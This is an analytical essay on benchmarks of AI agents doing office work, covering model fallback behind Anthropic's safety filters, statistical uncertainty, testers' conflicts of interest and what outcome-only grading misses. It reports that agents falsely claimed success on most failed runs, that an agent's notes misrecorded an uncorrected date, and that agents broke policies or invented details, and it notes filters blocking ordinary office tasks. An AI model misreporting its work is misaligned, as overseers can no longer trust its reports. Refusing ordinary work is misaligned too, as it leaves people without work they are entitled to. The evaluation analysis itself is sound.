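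Artificial Analysis could get more use out of the current tasks by putting the share of tasks fully completed into the Index instead of the AA score. Neon would then have 44 points left to gain, and models would no longer get credit in the Index for work that an employee still has to finish. But weak models would bunch together near zero, as they did in April, though that matters less for an index that people mainly use to choose among the best models.

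## Whether the scores are a fair comparison of models

Some entries on both leaderboards combine the work of two models. Anthropic runs its Claude Fable models behind a safety filter, and when the filter blocks a request, a second Anthropic model can take over, which Anthropic calls fallback. In July, Claude Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 18% of AutomationBench-AA tasks. In Zapier's run of Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 handled 260 of the 657 tasks, or 40%. That entry ranks above Opus 5, but its score includes the work of both models, while the Opus 5 score is for Opus 5 alone.

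### How fallback works

Fable 5.1 has the same trained parameters as Claude Mythos 5.1, which only approved customers can use directly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, including classifiers that automatically check every request. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the classifiers target offensive hacking techniques, a large part of biology and a narrow set of AI development tasks. Opus 4.8 currently answers the blocked hacking requests, and Opus 5 answers the others.

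The switch is automatic in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, a blocked request comes back as a refusal unless the customer has set up a fallback, so a tester has to decide how to score it.

The handover can also last longer than the step that caused it. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the blocked text stays in the conversation record and would trigger the filter again, so later turns can go straight to the second model. With that setup, an email that triggers the filter on the agent's third turn could leave Opus to do the rest of the task. Zapier describes a different split for Fable 5.1, in which Opus completes the refused steps and Fable finishes the task. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how its runs divided the work.

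### A model or a product

With fallback, a leaderboard ranks the combination of models that a customer gets from a particular setup. The ranking is useful to customers who will use the same setup, but less useful to someone who wants to know whether Fable is a better model than Opus.

Zapier has also changed how it treats refusals. Anthropic notes that blocked tasks scored zero for Fable 5, whereas Opus 5 could finish them for Fable 5.1. The rise from 17.05% to 31.4% between the two versions is therefore partly due to the rule change. If the filter stopped Fable 5 on 18% of tasks in Zapier's run too, about 118 tasks scored zero for that reason. If Opus 4.8 had taken over those tasks and completed its usual 15.5%, Fable 5 would have scored about 20%. On that estimate, the rule change accounts for about 3 of the 14 percentage points gained.

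The same difference affects the comparison between Fable 5's two scores, 17.4% at Zapier in June and 48.6% at Artificial Analysis in July. Perhaps 9 points of the 31-point gap came from Artificial Analysis letting Opus finish blocked tasks. Most of the rest came from partial credit.

Zapier doesn't say how many of Fable 5.1's 260 shared tasks ended in success. If the pair completed them at Opus 5's solo rate of 26.9%, that would be 70 successes, leaving 136 for Fable on its own 397 tasks. The estimates in the last two rows depend on this assumption.

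| What the score counts | Tasks completed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone, all tasks | 177 of 657 | 26.9% |
| Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, all tasks | 206 of 657 | 31.4% |
| Fable 5.1, only the tasks it did alone | 136 of 397 | about 34% |
| Fable 5.1, with every refusal a failure | 136 of 657 | about 21% |

Fable scores higher than Opus under one method and lower under another. With refusals counted as failures, Fable could stay ahead only if the pair had completed fewer than 29 of the 260 shared tasks.

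Other testers have had the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that allowed fallback and one that counted refusals as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, which moved it from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.22 points. The AutomationBench testers could publish both scores without extra runs if they kept a record of which tasks used the fallback.

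Zapier's current labels help, but they are inconsistent. It lists "Claude Fable 5.1 (with Opus 5 Fallback)", gives the number of shared tasks, and leaves the entry out of its rankings by business function as "not directly comparable". Fable 5.2 ran with Anthropic's default fallbacks enabled on every request, yet Zapier ranked it second in human resources on an earlier version of the page. Zapier doesn't explain why it treated the two entries differently, though it may regard the default setup as the product Anthropic sells. It also doesn't say how many of Fable 5.2's tasks fell back. For Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Zapier reran the refused tasks with fallback and kept the other results.

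Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.1 entry "max with fallback". Its September announcement doesn't name the fallback model or give the share of tasks that model worked on, although the July announcement did both for Fable 5.

Zapier's listed cost per task for Fable 5.1 leaves out the cost of using Opus, so it is only a minimum when comparing Fable's price with that of Google's or OpenAI's models. The missing amount could be large if Opus did much of the work on 40% of the tasks.

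### Why ordinary office work sets off the filter

None of the three companies explains why so many of these tasks set off the filter, when closing a sale has nothing to do with hacking or biology. Part of the reason is that Anthropic's filter covers everything the model reads, including files and data from connected apps. Bricken and colleagues call the safeguards "deliberately conservative" and say harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

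Other office tests have triggered them much less. When Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, which tests tool use in office and online-business apps, only 3.4% of attempts fell back to another model. Those attempts averaged 23.7 turns, while Opus 4.8 averaged 14 on AutomationBench-AA, so long runs probably don't explain the higher rate there.

The style of the requests may matter more. In AutomationBench, an agent searches for web addresses and writes its own requests to them, which a classifier could flag as probing a system for weaknesses. The tasks also contain misleading records and what Shepard and Salimans call "adversarial inputs". These are guesses, but Zapier could test them. When Anthropic's API blocks a request, it usually reports a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and Zapier could publish the total for each category without revealing any task.

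Different companies measured the 18% and the 40%, so the rise doesn't show that the filter became stricter. LatchBio, which tests models on biology, found that on one benchmark Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with one agent program and 16.8% with another. Anthropic also adjusts its filters between releases, so a score with fallback may go out of date even if the model stays the same. But the effect can be small. Fable 5 scored 43.6% on APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of professional work, and 43.3% after Anthropic withdrew it and released it again with added safeguards.

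### Fable 5.1 on both leaderboards

Zapier and Artificial Analysis both ran Fable 5.1 on the private tasks. Nearly all the settings they disclose match.

| Setting | Zapier | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 657 private tasks | 657 private tasks |
| Benchmark version | 1.0.6 | 1.0.6 |
| Tools | API search and execute | API search and execute |
| Limit per task | 50 turns | 50 turns |
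| Attempts per task | 1 | 1 |
| Reasoning effort | max | max |
| Fallback model | Opus 5 | not named |
| Tasks fully completed | 31.4% | 32.1% |

The results differ by five tasks. For Opus 5, Zapier reports 26.9% and Artificial Analysis reports 28.3%, a difference of nine tasks. Artificial Analysis got the higher figure both times, but two cases are too few to suggest a pattern.

This agreement is good evidence that the runs are reproducible. If Zapier had favored Anthropic when it ran the models, or if either company had made a serious mistake in its setup, the figures would probably be further apart.

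The agreement between the two leaderboards isn't evidence that the tasks are valid, because both companies used the same requests, simulated apps and assertions. If 50 tasks had a missing record or an impossible check, a model would fail them on any leaderboard that used the same files, and the totals would still agree.

### How much of a gap is chance

The 657 tasks are a sample of the office work that Zapier could have turned into tasks. Another 657 would have given the same model a somewhat different score. If the tasks were an independent random sample, the standard error of a pass rate *p*, which measures this uncertainty, would be:

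√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 657)

The binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.95 points for a rate of 50% and 1.8 points for Fable 5.1's 31.4%. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so Fable 5.1's true rate on this kind of work could be anywhere from about 28% to 35%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Zapier built the tasks from groups of similar workflows and they aren't fully independent. For AA scores, which include partial credit, the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error if the tasks are independent.

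Zapier's figure of 1% for run-to-run variation measures only how much the total changes when the same model attempts the same tasks again. The standard error already includes that variation, so adding the two would count it twice. Repeating the test reduces only the run-to-run part. Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that it chooses the number of repeats so that Index totals are accurate to within a point at 95% confidence, but repeats can't show how a model would do on different tasks.

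Comparisons between two models can be more precise, because both attempt the same tasks. If the sample happens to be hard, both scores fall, and the difference between them changes less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by counting only the tasks on which the two results differ. If model A alone completes *a* tasks and model B alone completes *b*, the standard error of the difference between nearly equal scores is about:

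√(*a* + *b*) ÷ 657

In April, Opus 4.7 completed about 46 tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and Gemini completed about 44 that Opus failed. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √90 ÷ 657, or 1.4 points. It would have been 1.6 points if each model had been tested on a separate sample of tasks. Using the same tasks reduced the error only a little because these two models mostly succeeded on different ones. The reduction is much larger when two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

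Fable 5 scored 48.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.5%. If they had been tested on separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be as much as 2.8 points. Calculating a paired standard error, which accounts for both models doing the same tasks, requires task-by-task results, which Artificial Analysis doesn't publish. If the correlation between the two models' task scores were 0.8, which is plausible for models from the same company, the standard error would be 1.2 points, twelve times the gap. Two runs of Opus alone could easily differ by more than a tenth of a point. By contrast, the six-point gap between Opus and Gemini 3.5 Flash is more than two standard errors even without pairing.

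Artificial Analysis says fallback probably explains why Fable gained so little over Opus. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. If Opus did as well on the tasks it took over as it did alone, Fable's lead came entirely from the other 82% of tasks:

overall lead = 0.82 × lead on the tasks Fable did alone

A five-point lead on those tasks would still have left Fable four points ahead overall. To cancel that overall lead, scores on the shared tasks would have had to be about 22 points lower than when Opus did them alone. That could happen if switching models partway through a task caused serious confusion, but there is no published evidence that it did. Fable may have been about as good as Opus at this work under the partial-credit rule, or chance may have hidden a lead of two or three points.

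### What "independent" covers

Artificial Analysis calls AutomationBench-AA "our independent leaderboard" and says in the same announcement that it partnered with Zapier. Both descriptions are accurate, because Artificial Analysis runs and scores the test independently but uses Zapier's tasks and assertions. A customer therefore still has to trust Zapier's judgment about what counts as good office work.

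Zapier has a commercial interest in the subject. At the end of its leaderboard page, it invites readers to try the models in Zapier, and it advertises a session on choosing models with "AutomationBench results as proof". It has no obvious reason to favor one AI company, since it sells automation that works with models from several of them. But its choice of work to test could be biased, because Zapier's business is connecting apps through their APIs, and it treats that in the benchmark as the central problem in automating an office. Zapier also benefits commercially from the result of its experiment with different tools, in which Gemini scored higher with Zapier's own actions than with raw APIs.

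AI companies also had some access. Shepard and Salimans thank Anthropic and OpenAI for early feedback, and Clifton says any model provider can request an evaluation on the private set. Google isn't thanked by name, but its models now lead both leaderboards, so early access doesn't seem to have given Anthropic and OpenAI a lasting advantage.

Private evaluations still allow selective reporting. Suppose a developer submitted five equally good versions of a model and published only the best result. If run-to-run variation had a standard deviation of one point, the published score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Clifton's announcement doesn't say whether Zapier publishes every result it produces. A separate run by Artificial Analysis is a useful check on selective reporting, because a version chosen for its high score would probably score lower the second time.

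Artificial Analysis has its own conflicts of interest. Some of the AI companies that pay it for private testing may also appear in its public rankings. Its listed backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Adam D'Angelo and Andrew Ng. D'Angelo has served on OpenAI's board, and Friedman and Gross joined Meta in 2025. Both companies have models in the rankings. No published evidence shows that a customer or investor has influenced a score, and Artificial Analysis would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting its results.

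Apart from refusing payment for public listings, Artificial Analysis's main stated safeguard is what its founders call a "mystery shopper" policy. It opens accounts that don't use its own web domain and repeats its tests through them, because an AI company could give a tester private access to a better model than customers get. Micah Hill-Smith, one of the founders, said AI companies accept the policy because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat. The policy doesn't protect against a developer training heavily on similar tasks, because customers would get the same model.

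The founders described these safeguards in a Latent Space interview with Shawn Wang, who is also one of their investors. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Ng's company, DeepLearning.AI, discloses that Ng invested in Artificial Analysis. DeepLearning.AI's article about Fable's benchmark problems reports scores from Artificial Analysis but doesn't disclose his investment.

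### Who has seen the private tasks

A model's developer could see most of a task in the private set without seeing how it is graded. Zapier has the set, and Artificial Analysis says it keeps internal copies of all its evaluation datasets. When either company tests a model through the developer's API, it has to send the developer the requests and whatever records the agent reads. The assertions can stay on the tester's computer, because the grading program runs there after the agent stops.

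The developer's terms determine how long it keeps that text. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to test the model on its private questions under that condition. Artificial Analysis and Zapier did test Fable on their private tasks, and neither says whether it negotiated different terms.

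Retaining text for 30 days is very different from training on it, and no one has reported that a developer trained on these tasks. But testing each new model sends its developer the same 657 tasks again. Zapier could check for leaks by writing a small set of new tasks to the same standard and comparing scores on the two sets. If one model did much better on the old tasks than on the new ones, and other models didn't, that would be a reason to investigate.

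## What checking the final data leaves out

Zapier grades only the final data, so an agent's false report of success doesn't affect its score. Shepard and Salimans found that in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT 5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. A grader that read only the agents' closing messages could have accepted all of these false reports.

The last column below shows the estimated score such a grader would have given, assuming each model also reported success whenever it had completed the task.

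| Model | Tasks completed | Failures reported as success | Score from closing messages alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.9% | 72% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.6% | 91% | 92% |
| GPT 5.4 | 7.6% | 84% | 85% |

Gemini would have led Opus by 17 points just because it reported success more often. On the same assumption, about 13% of Opus's reports of success were correct.

Reading the agent's working notes as well might not help. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate business software through a web browser. One task was to process an expense claim. Partway through, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that it had dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20. It opened the bill to correct the date but never checked whether the correction had worked. Its later notes recorded the bill as created and paid, and its final summary gave the date as March 20. A check of the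 data showed that the accounting program still had March 19.

In more technical work, agents also misjudge when they have finished. In *DeployBench* (2026), agents had to get published research software running on a bare machine. In 102 of the 181 failed runs, the agent stopped on its own.

On AutomationBench, agents often failed because they stopped searching too soon. For example, they assumed a fact was in the customer database when it was in a spreadsheet. They also skipped items on lists and paraphrased text they should have copied. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026), a new run of an office test from 2024, describes a related mistake. Many of the test's search tools return at most five results, and a model that got exactly five sometimes assumed there were no more.

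A check on the final data can catch all of these mistakes, but it can't show which one the agent made. A missing record looks the same whether the agent never found the information or found it but didn't enter it. A company would also need the log of the agent's actions to fix the cause.

### Harm that the final data doesn't show

Suppose a manager asks an agent to share the holiday calendar with all staff. The agent shares the salary spreadsheet by mistake, notices a minute later, removes the access and shares the calendar. The final data is correct, but any employee could have opened the spreadsheet in that minute.

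Checking the final business records can't reveal whether an agent read private information it didn't need, because reading doesn't change the records. For example, an agent that needs one employee's start date might open every personnel file, including the medical notes.

Other damage is visible in the final data, but no assertion checks for it. For the fire-drill task, Shepard and Salimans list six mistakes: creating any of four wrong tasks or posting in either of two wrong Slack channels. An agent could complete the task and also delete the 30 unrelated emails in the inbox without making any of these mistakes.

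WorkBench is better at catching unexpected damage because its grading program compares the final data with a complete answer key. An unwanted change counts against the agent even if nobody wrote a check for it. But this method needs a single correct final state or a list of acceptable variations, and both are harder to define when an agent writes its own messages.

Zapier ignores the agent's closing report when scoring AutomationBench, so an agent that fails and admits it gets the same zero as one that fails and claims success. The best model in late November completed 56% of the tasks. If it reported success in 72% of its failures, as Opus 4.7 did, about 36% of its success reports would be false. If it did so in only 20% of failures, about 14% would be false. Employees could trust the second agent's reports far more, though both agents would have the same score. Zapier's leaderboard page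 still gives only the April figures, so a buyer can't tell which case current models are closer to.

### How often good outcomes hide bad conduct

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how much outcome checks can miss. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. GPT-5 then judged each run by reading the full transcript alongside the company's policy. Cao and colleagues rejected a success if the agent had, for instance, broken a policy, misstated one to the customer, invented a detail or claimed an action it hadn't taken.

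They rejected between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and the type of business. The share of tasks that a model passed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%, and the ranking of the models changed.

Those figures probably overstate the problem for AutomationBench. Many of the violations were false or unsupported statements to customers, and an AutomationBench agent has no customer to talk to during a task. GPT-5 also judged its own runs along with its competitors', and any false alarms would raise the rejection rate. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand, though, and found faults in τ-bench itself as well as in the agents.

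Breaking a procedure isn't always harmful either. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an automatic checker for agents' logs, which found violations in runs with perfect scores on a later version of τ-bench. By far the most common was sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The instructions prohibited this, but it often made no difference to the result. A more worrying violation was doing arithmetic without the required calculator, though the answer could still be right.

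Shepard and Salimans have a reasonable case for ignoring such details. They wanted agents to be free to combine changes or work in an unexpected order, and several endpoints can produce the same result. They also argue that businesses care about an automation's effects, and that grading the final data keeps the focus on them.

That argument works better for traditional automation than for agents. When a person has fixed every step in advance, the company knows which files the program will open. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the company has more reason to care how the agent reached the result.

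Zapier could check some of what is missed without a model judge. A program could search the log for prohibited actions, such as opening a salary file or giving an outsider access, without restricting how the agent does the rest of the task. Agents could also end each run by choosing "done", "partly done" or "not done", and a program could compare that answer with the actual result. This would fit Zapier's existing rule that an agent must record its judgments as data.

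### Correct work that fails a text check

In the fire-drill task, the user asks the agent to add the drill to a project and "Let #ops-updates know once it's created." One assertion requires the Slack message to contain "Due: 2026-02-18". A message that gave the due date as February 18 would fail, though it would be just as clear to the staff. The request as Shepard and Salimans print it doesn't specify that format, but they shortened the data for print, so the full email or the policy might.

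Shepard and Salimans accept this strictness because it makes grades repeatable. The check is fair when the agent has clear instructions to copy a phrase, since another program may depend on the exact wording. Without those instructions, it measures whether the agent guessed the task writer's preference.

Styles and Miller's corrections to WorkBench show how much such faults can matter. All ten of its simple email tasks showed line breaks as codes in the request but as real line breaks in the answer key, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed. In 56 other tasks, a chart with the right data could fail because its filename ended in the wrong date. One task penalized an agent for refusing to move a meeting past 6 p.m., although the request prohibited late meetings.

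After the corrections to WorkBench, GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57% with no change to the model. WorkBench had been public for two years, so anyone could have looked for these faults. Only a few companies can inspect AutomationBench's private tasks, which makes similar faults harder to find. Keeping the tasks private also helps keep their answers out of models' training data. Styles and Miller can't rule out that newer models saw WorkBench's answers in training.

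Even perfect text checks on the final data can't grade a task that only asks for an answer. If a manager asks which customers are late with their payments, the agent should answer without changing anything in the apps. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) raises a similar objection about tasks that do change data, because the agent may leave the right data behind and still return the wrong result to the person or program that needs it.

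### Other tests of office work

**SaaS-Bench** tests whether agents can use software through its screens, which AutomationBench leaves out because its agents use APIs. The tasks run in 23 real open-source programs for purposes such as accounting, healthcare administration and project management. Agents have to log in, fill in forms and find their way around, usually for more than 100 steps. Code checks the final data and simple text, and a model judge grades open-ended work such as reports.

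In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each fully completed four of the 106 tasks (3.8%), the most of any model. Opus also had the highest partial score, 43.9%.

Real software can cause agents to make mistakes that they might not make in a simulation. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record for a company called Arcturus Digital. It also entered the name of the company's contact, Elena Vasquez, and the accounting program created an individual customer under her name. The agent attached two invoices and a payment to that record. A later report showed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, so the agent concluded that everything was correct. Shi and colleagues found that the agent lost 10 of the task's 33 points because of this one mistake.

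SaaS-Bench can test whether an agent can handle software with no convenient API, but its scores also depend on how well the agent understands the work. In many failures, the agent never created the required record, perhaps because it couldn't find the right screen. AutomationBench is a better test of whether an agent can choose the right record and apply the right rule. Its 657 tasks also make it better at separating models with similar scores.

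**EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA** is much closer to AutomationBench. ServiceNow, which sells software for corporate IT and other departments, developed the original test with academic partners. Agents use ready-made tools to change business databases, and SQL queries (database lookups) check the result. To pass a task, an agent must satisfy every check.

Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) gives an example in which the agent prepares for an audit. It has to:

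- create a copy-protected folder with four documents, including one with $47.2 million of revenue broken down by quarter;
- star the folder and give two auditors access that expires on February 28;
- mark two IT incidents as resolved;
- delete an obsolete budget report.

According to Artificial Analysis, the five checks cover the two incidents, the folder, the number of files in it and the auditors' access. An agent could apparently pass even if it left the four documents blank and kept the old budget report, but it would fail if it added a useful fifth document.

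EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA therefore leaves out many of the same checks as AutomationBench. Its main advantage for a buyer is that it covers IT service work. Artificial Analysis also runs each of its tasks three times, which gives a better idea of how consistent a model is. In AutomationBench, the model must also find the right API endpoint and write a valid request to it.

Since July, the best score on AutomationBench-AA has risen by 31 points, while the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has barely changed. Claude Fable 5 led EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA with 51% in July and still leads with 51.1% on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has run newer models on both tests, including GPT-6.2 Astra, though the exact models and settings may differ between the two.

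EnterpriseOps-Gym may contain many tasks that no agent can pass, which would hold the top score down. Or recent models may have improved more at AutomationBench's kind of task than at office work in general. The two leaderboards don't show which explanation is right, so a 31-point rise on one of them may not mean a similar improvement in a company's own systems.

**AA-Briefcase** tests agents on work that people read, such as board presentations, financial models and memos. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects with nearly 2,000 source files. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey helped write the tasks. AI models grade each document against a list of criteria, and also compare pairs of documents on their analysis and how professional they look.

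According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in June but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. AA-Briefcase's headline score is now an Elo rating, a single number calculated from the results of paired contests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* leaderboard with 1811. Gemini 4 Neon, which is first on AutomationBench-AA, has 1697 and is behind four other models. On the standard Elo scale, a 114-point gap means that the higher-rated side wins about two contests in three.

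A judge on AA-Briefcase can recognize a sound argument in any wording, which an exact text check can't do. But it is given only the finished document and the grading criteria, not the source files. Artificial Analysis tells judges not to fail a citation merely because they can't open the source, so a convincing but invented citation could pass a criterion that requires only a citation. The judges for the list of criteria are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, companies whose models compete on the leaderboard.

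An AA-Briefcase agent also can't do the kind of damage AutomationBench checks for, such as emailing the wrong customer or overwriting a sales record, because it works offline from source files it can't alter. However, Artificial Analysis lets the agent abandon an impossible task and explain why, an option AutomationBench doesn't provide.

### One model, four very different scores

Four of these tests have strict results for Claude Fable 5 from June or July 2026:

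| Test | What counts as a completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench | The final data matches the answer key | 98% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA | Every database check passes | 51% |
| AutomationBench | Every scored assertion passes | 17% |
| AA-Briefcase | The document meets every criterion | 3% |

Fallback would probably have added only about three points to the AutomationBench figure. All four tests are meant to represent office work, so none of these percentages is the share of office work that Fable could do. WorkBench has short tasks and a tidy inbox of 500 emails. AA-Briefcase may require an agent to reconcile hundreds of files, and one weak paragraph can prevent a perfect result.

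The ranking of models can also change between benchmarks. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 were half a point apart on AutomationBench-AA in July, and Flash was three points ahead on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA. On SaaS-Bench, where agents use a screen, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 43.8% and Flash had 23.3%. Flash also did poorly on AA-Briefcase, where GPT-5.5 came fourth. A company that chose Flash for its low price and good AutomationBench-AA score could be disappointed if it used the model to operate old software or write board papers.

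*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends identifying the activity, the setting, the work product and the part of that product that a test evaluates. A high AutomationBench score is evidence that an agent can make the right changes across several simulated apps with nobody to ask. It doesn't show whether customers will like the agent's emails or whether the agent handles private data carefully.

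A company also has to decide how much checking the agent needs. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes setting a reliability target, then looking for the cheapest form of human oversight that meets it and confirming the choice on separate test cases. An agent that completes 56% of tasks could be worth using if employees can check its work in seconds, while one that completes 90% may not be if its remaining errors are expensive and hard to find.

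### Do higher scores lead to more work done?

The best evidence from 2026 on whether benchmark gains carry over to real work is about programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses a 19-day period in June when a U.S. export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro.

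Hua tracked 297 of these developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. She measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into a project within seven days. This share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher.

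She also studied developers across five other upgrades to newer models. The share of accepted changes fell by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. Accepted changes per developer per week rose by 2.4%, with a range from a 4.9% fall to a 10.2% rise.

These results are a reason not to treat a benchmark gain as a gain in output, but they don't show that better models are useless. Before Fable's release, 92.7% of its future users' changes were already accepted within a week, so the acceptance rate had little room to rise. Acceptance is also a weak measure of code quality, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers themselves had accepted 95%, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The developers also didn't use Fable for everything, which would dilute any benefit.

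According to Hua, nobody had previously tested whether a model with a higher coding score gets more real work done. The evidence for office agents is even weaker, because the results above come from simulated work or test installations of real software. Styles and Miller themselves call WorkBench's scores an optimistic estimate of reliability in a real workplace.

A company that wanted to repeat Hua's comparison with office agents would need a better measure than the number of requests marked as done, because agents that report success too readily would push that number close to 100% whatever they had achieved. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends counting the time people spend on setup, supervision and correction, along with the cost of maintenance and the harm from errors. The company could give two models similar requests for a month and compare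 those totals. If the model with the higher AutomationBench-AA score needed just as much correction, its higher score would be of little use to the company.
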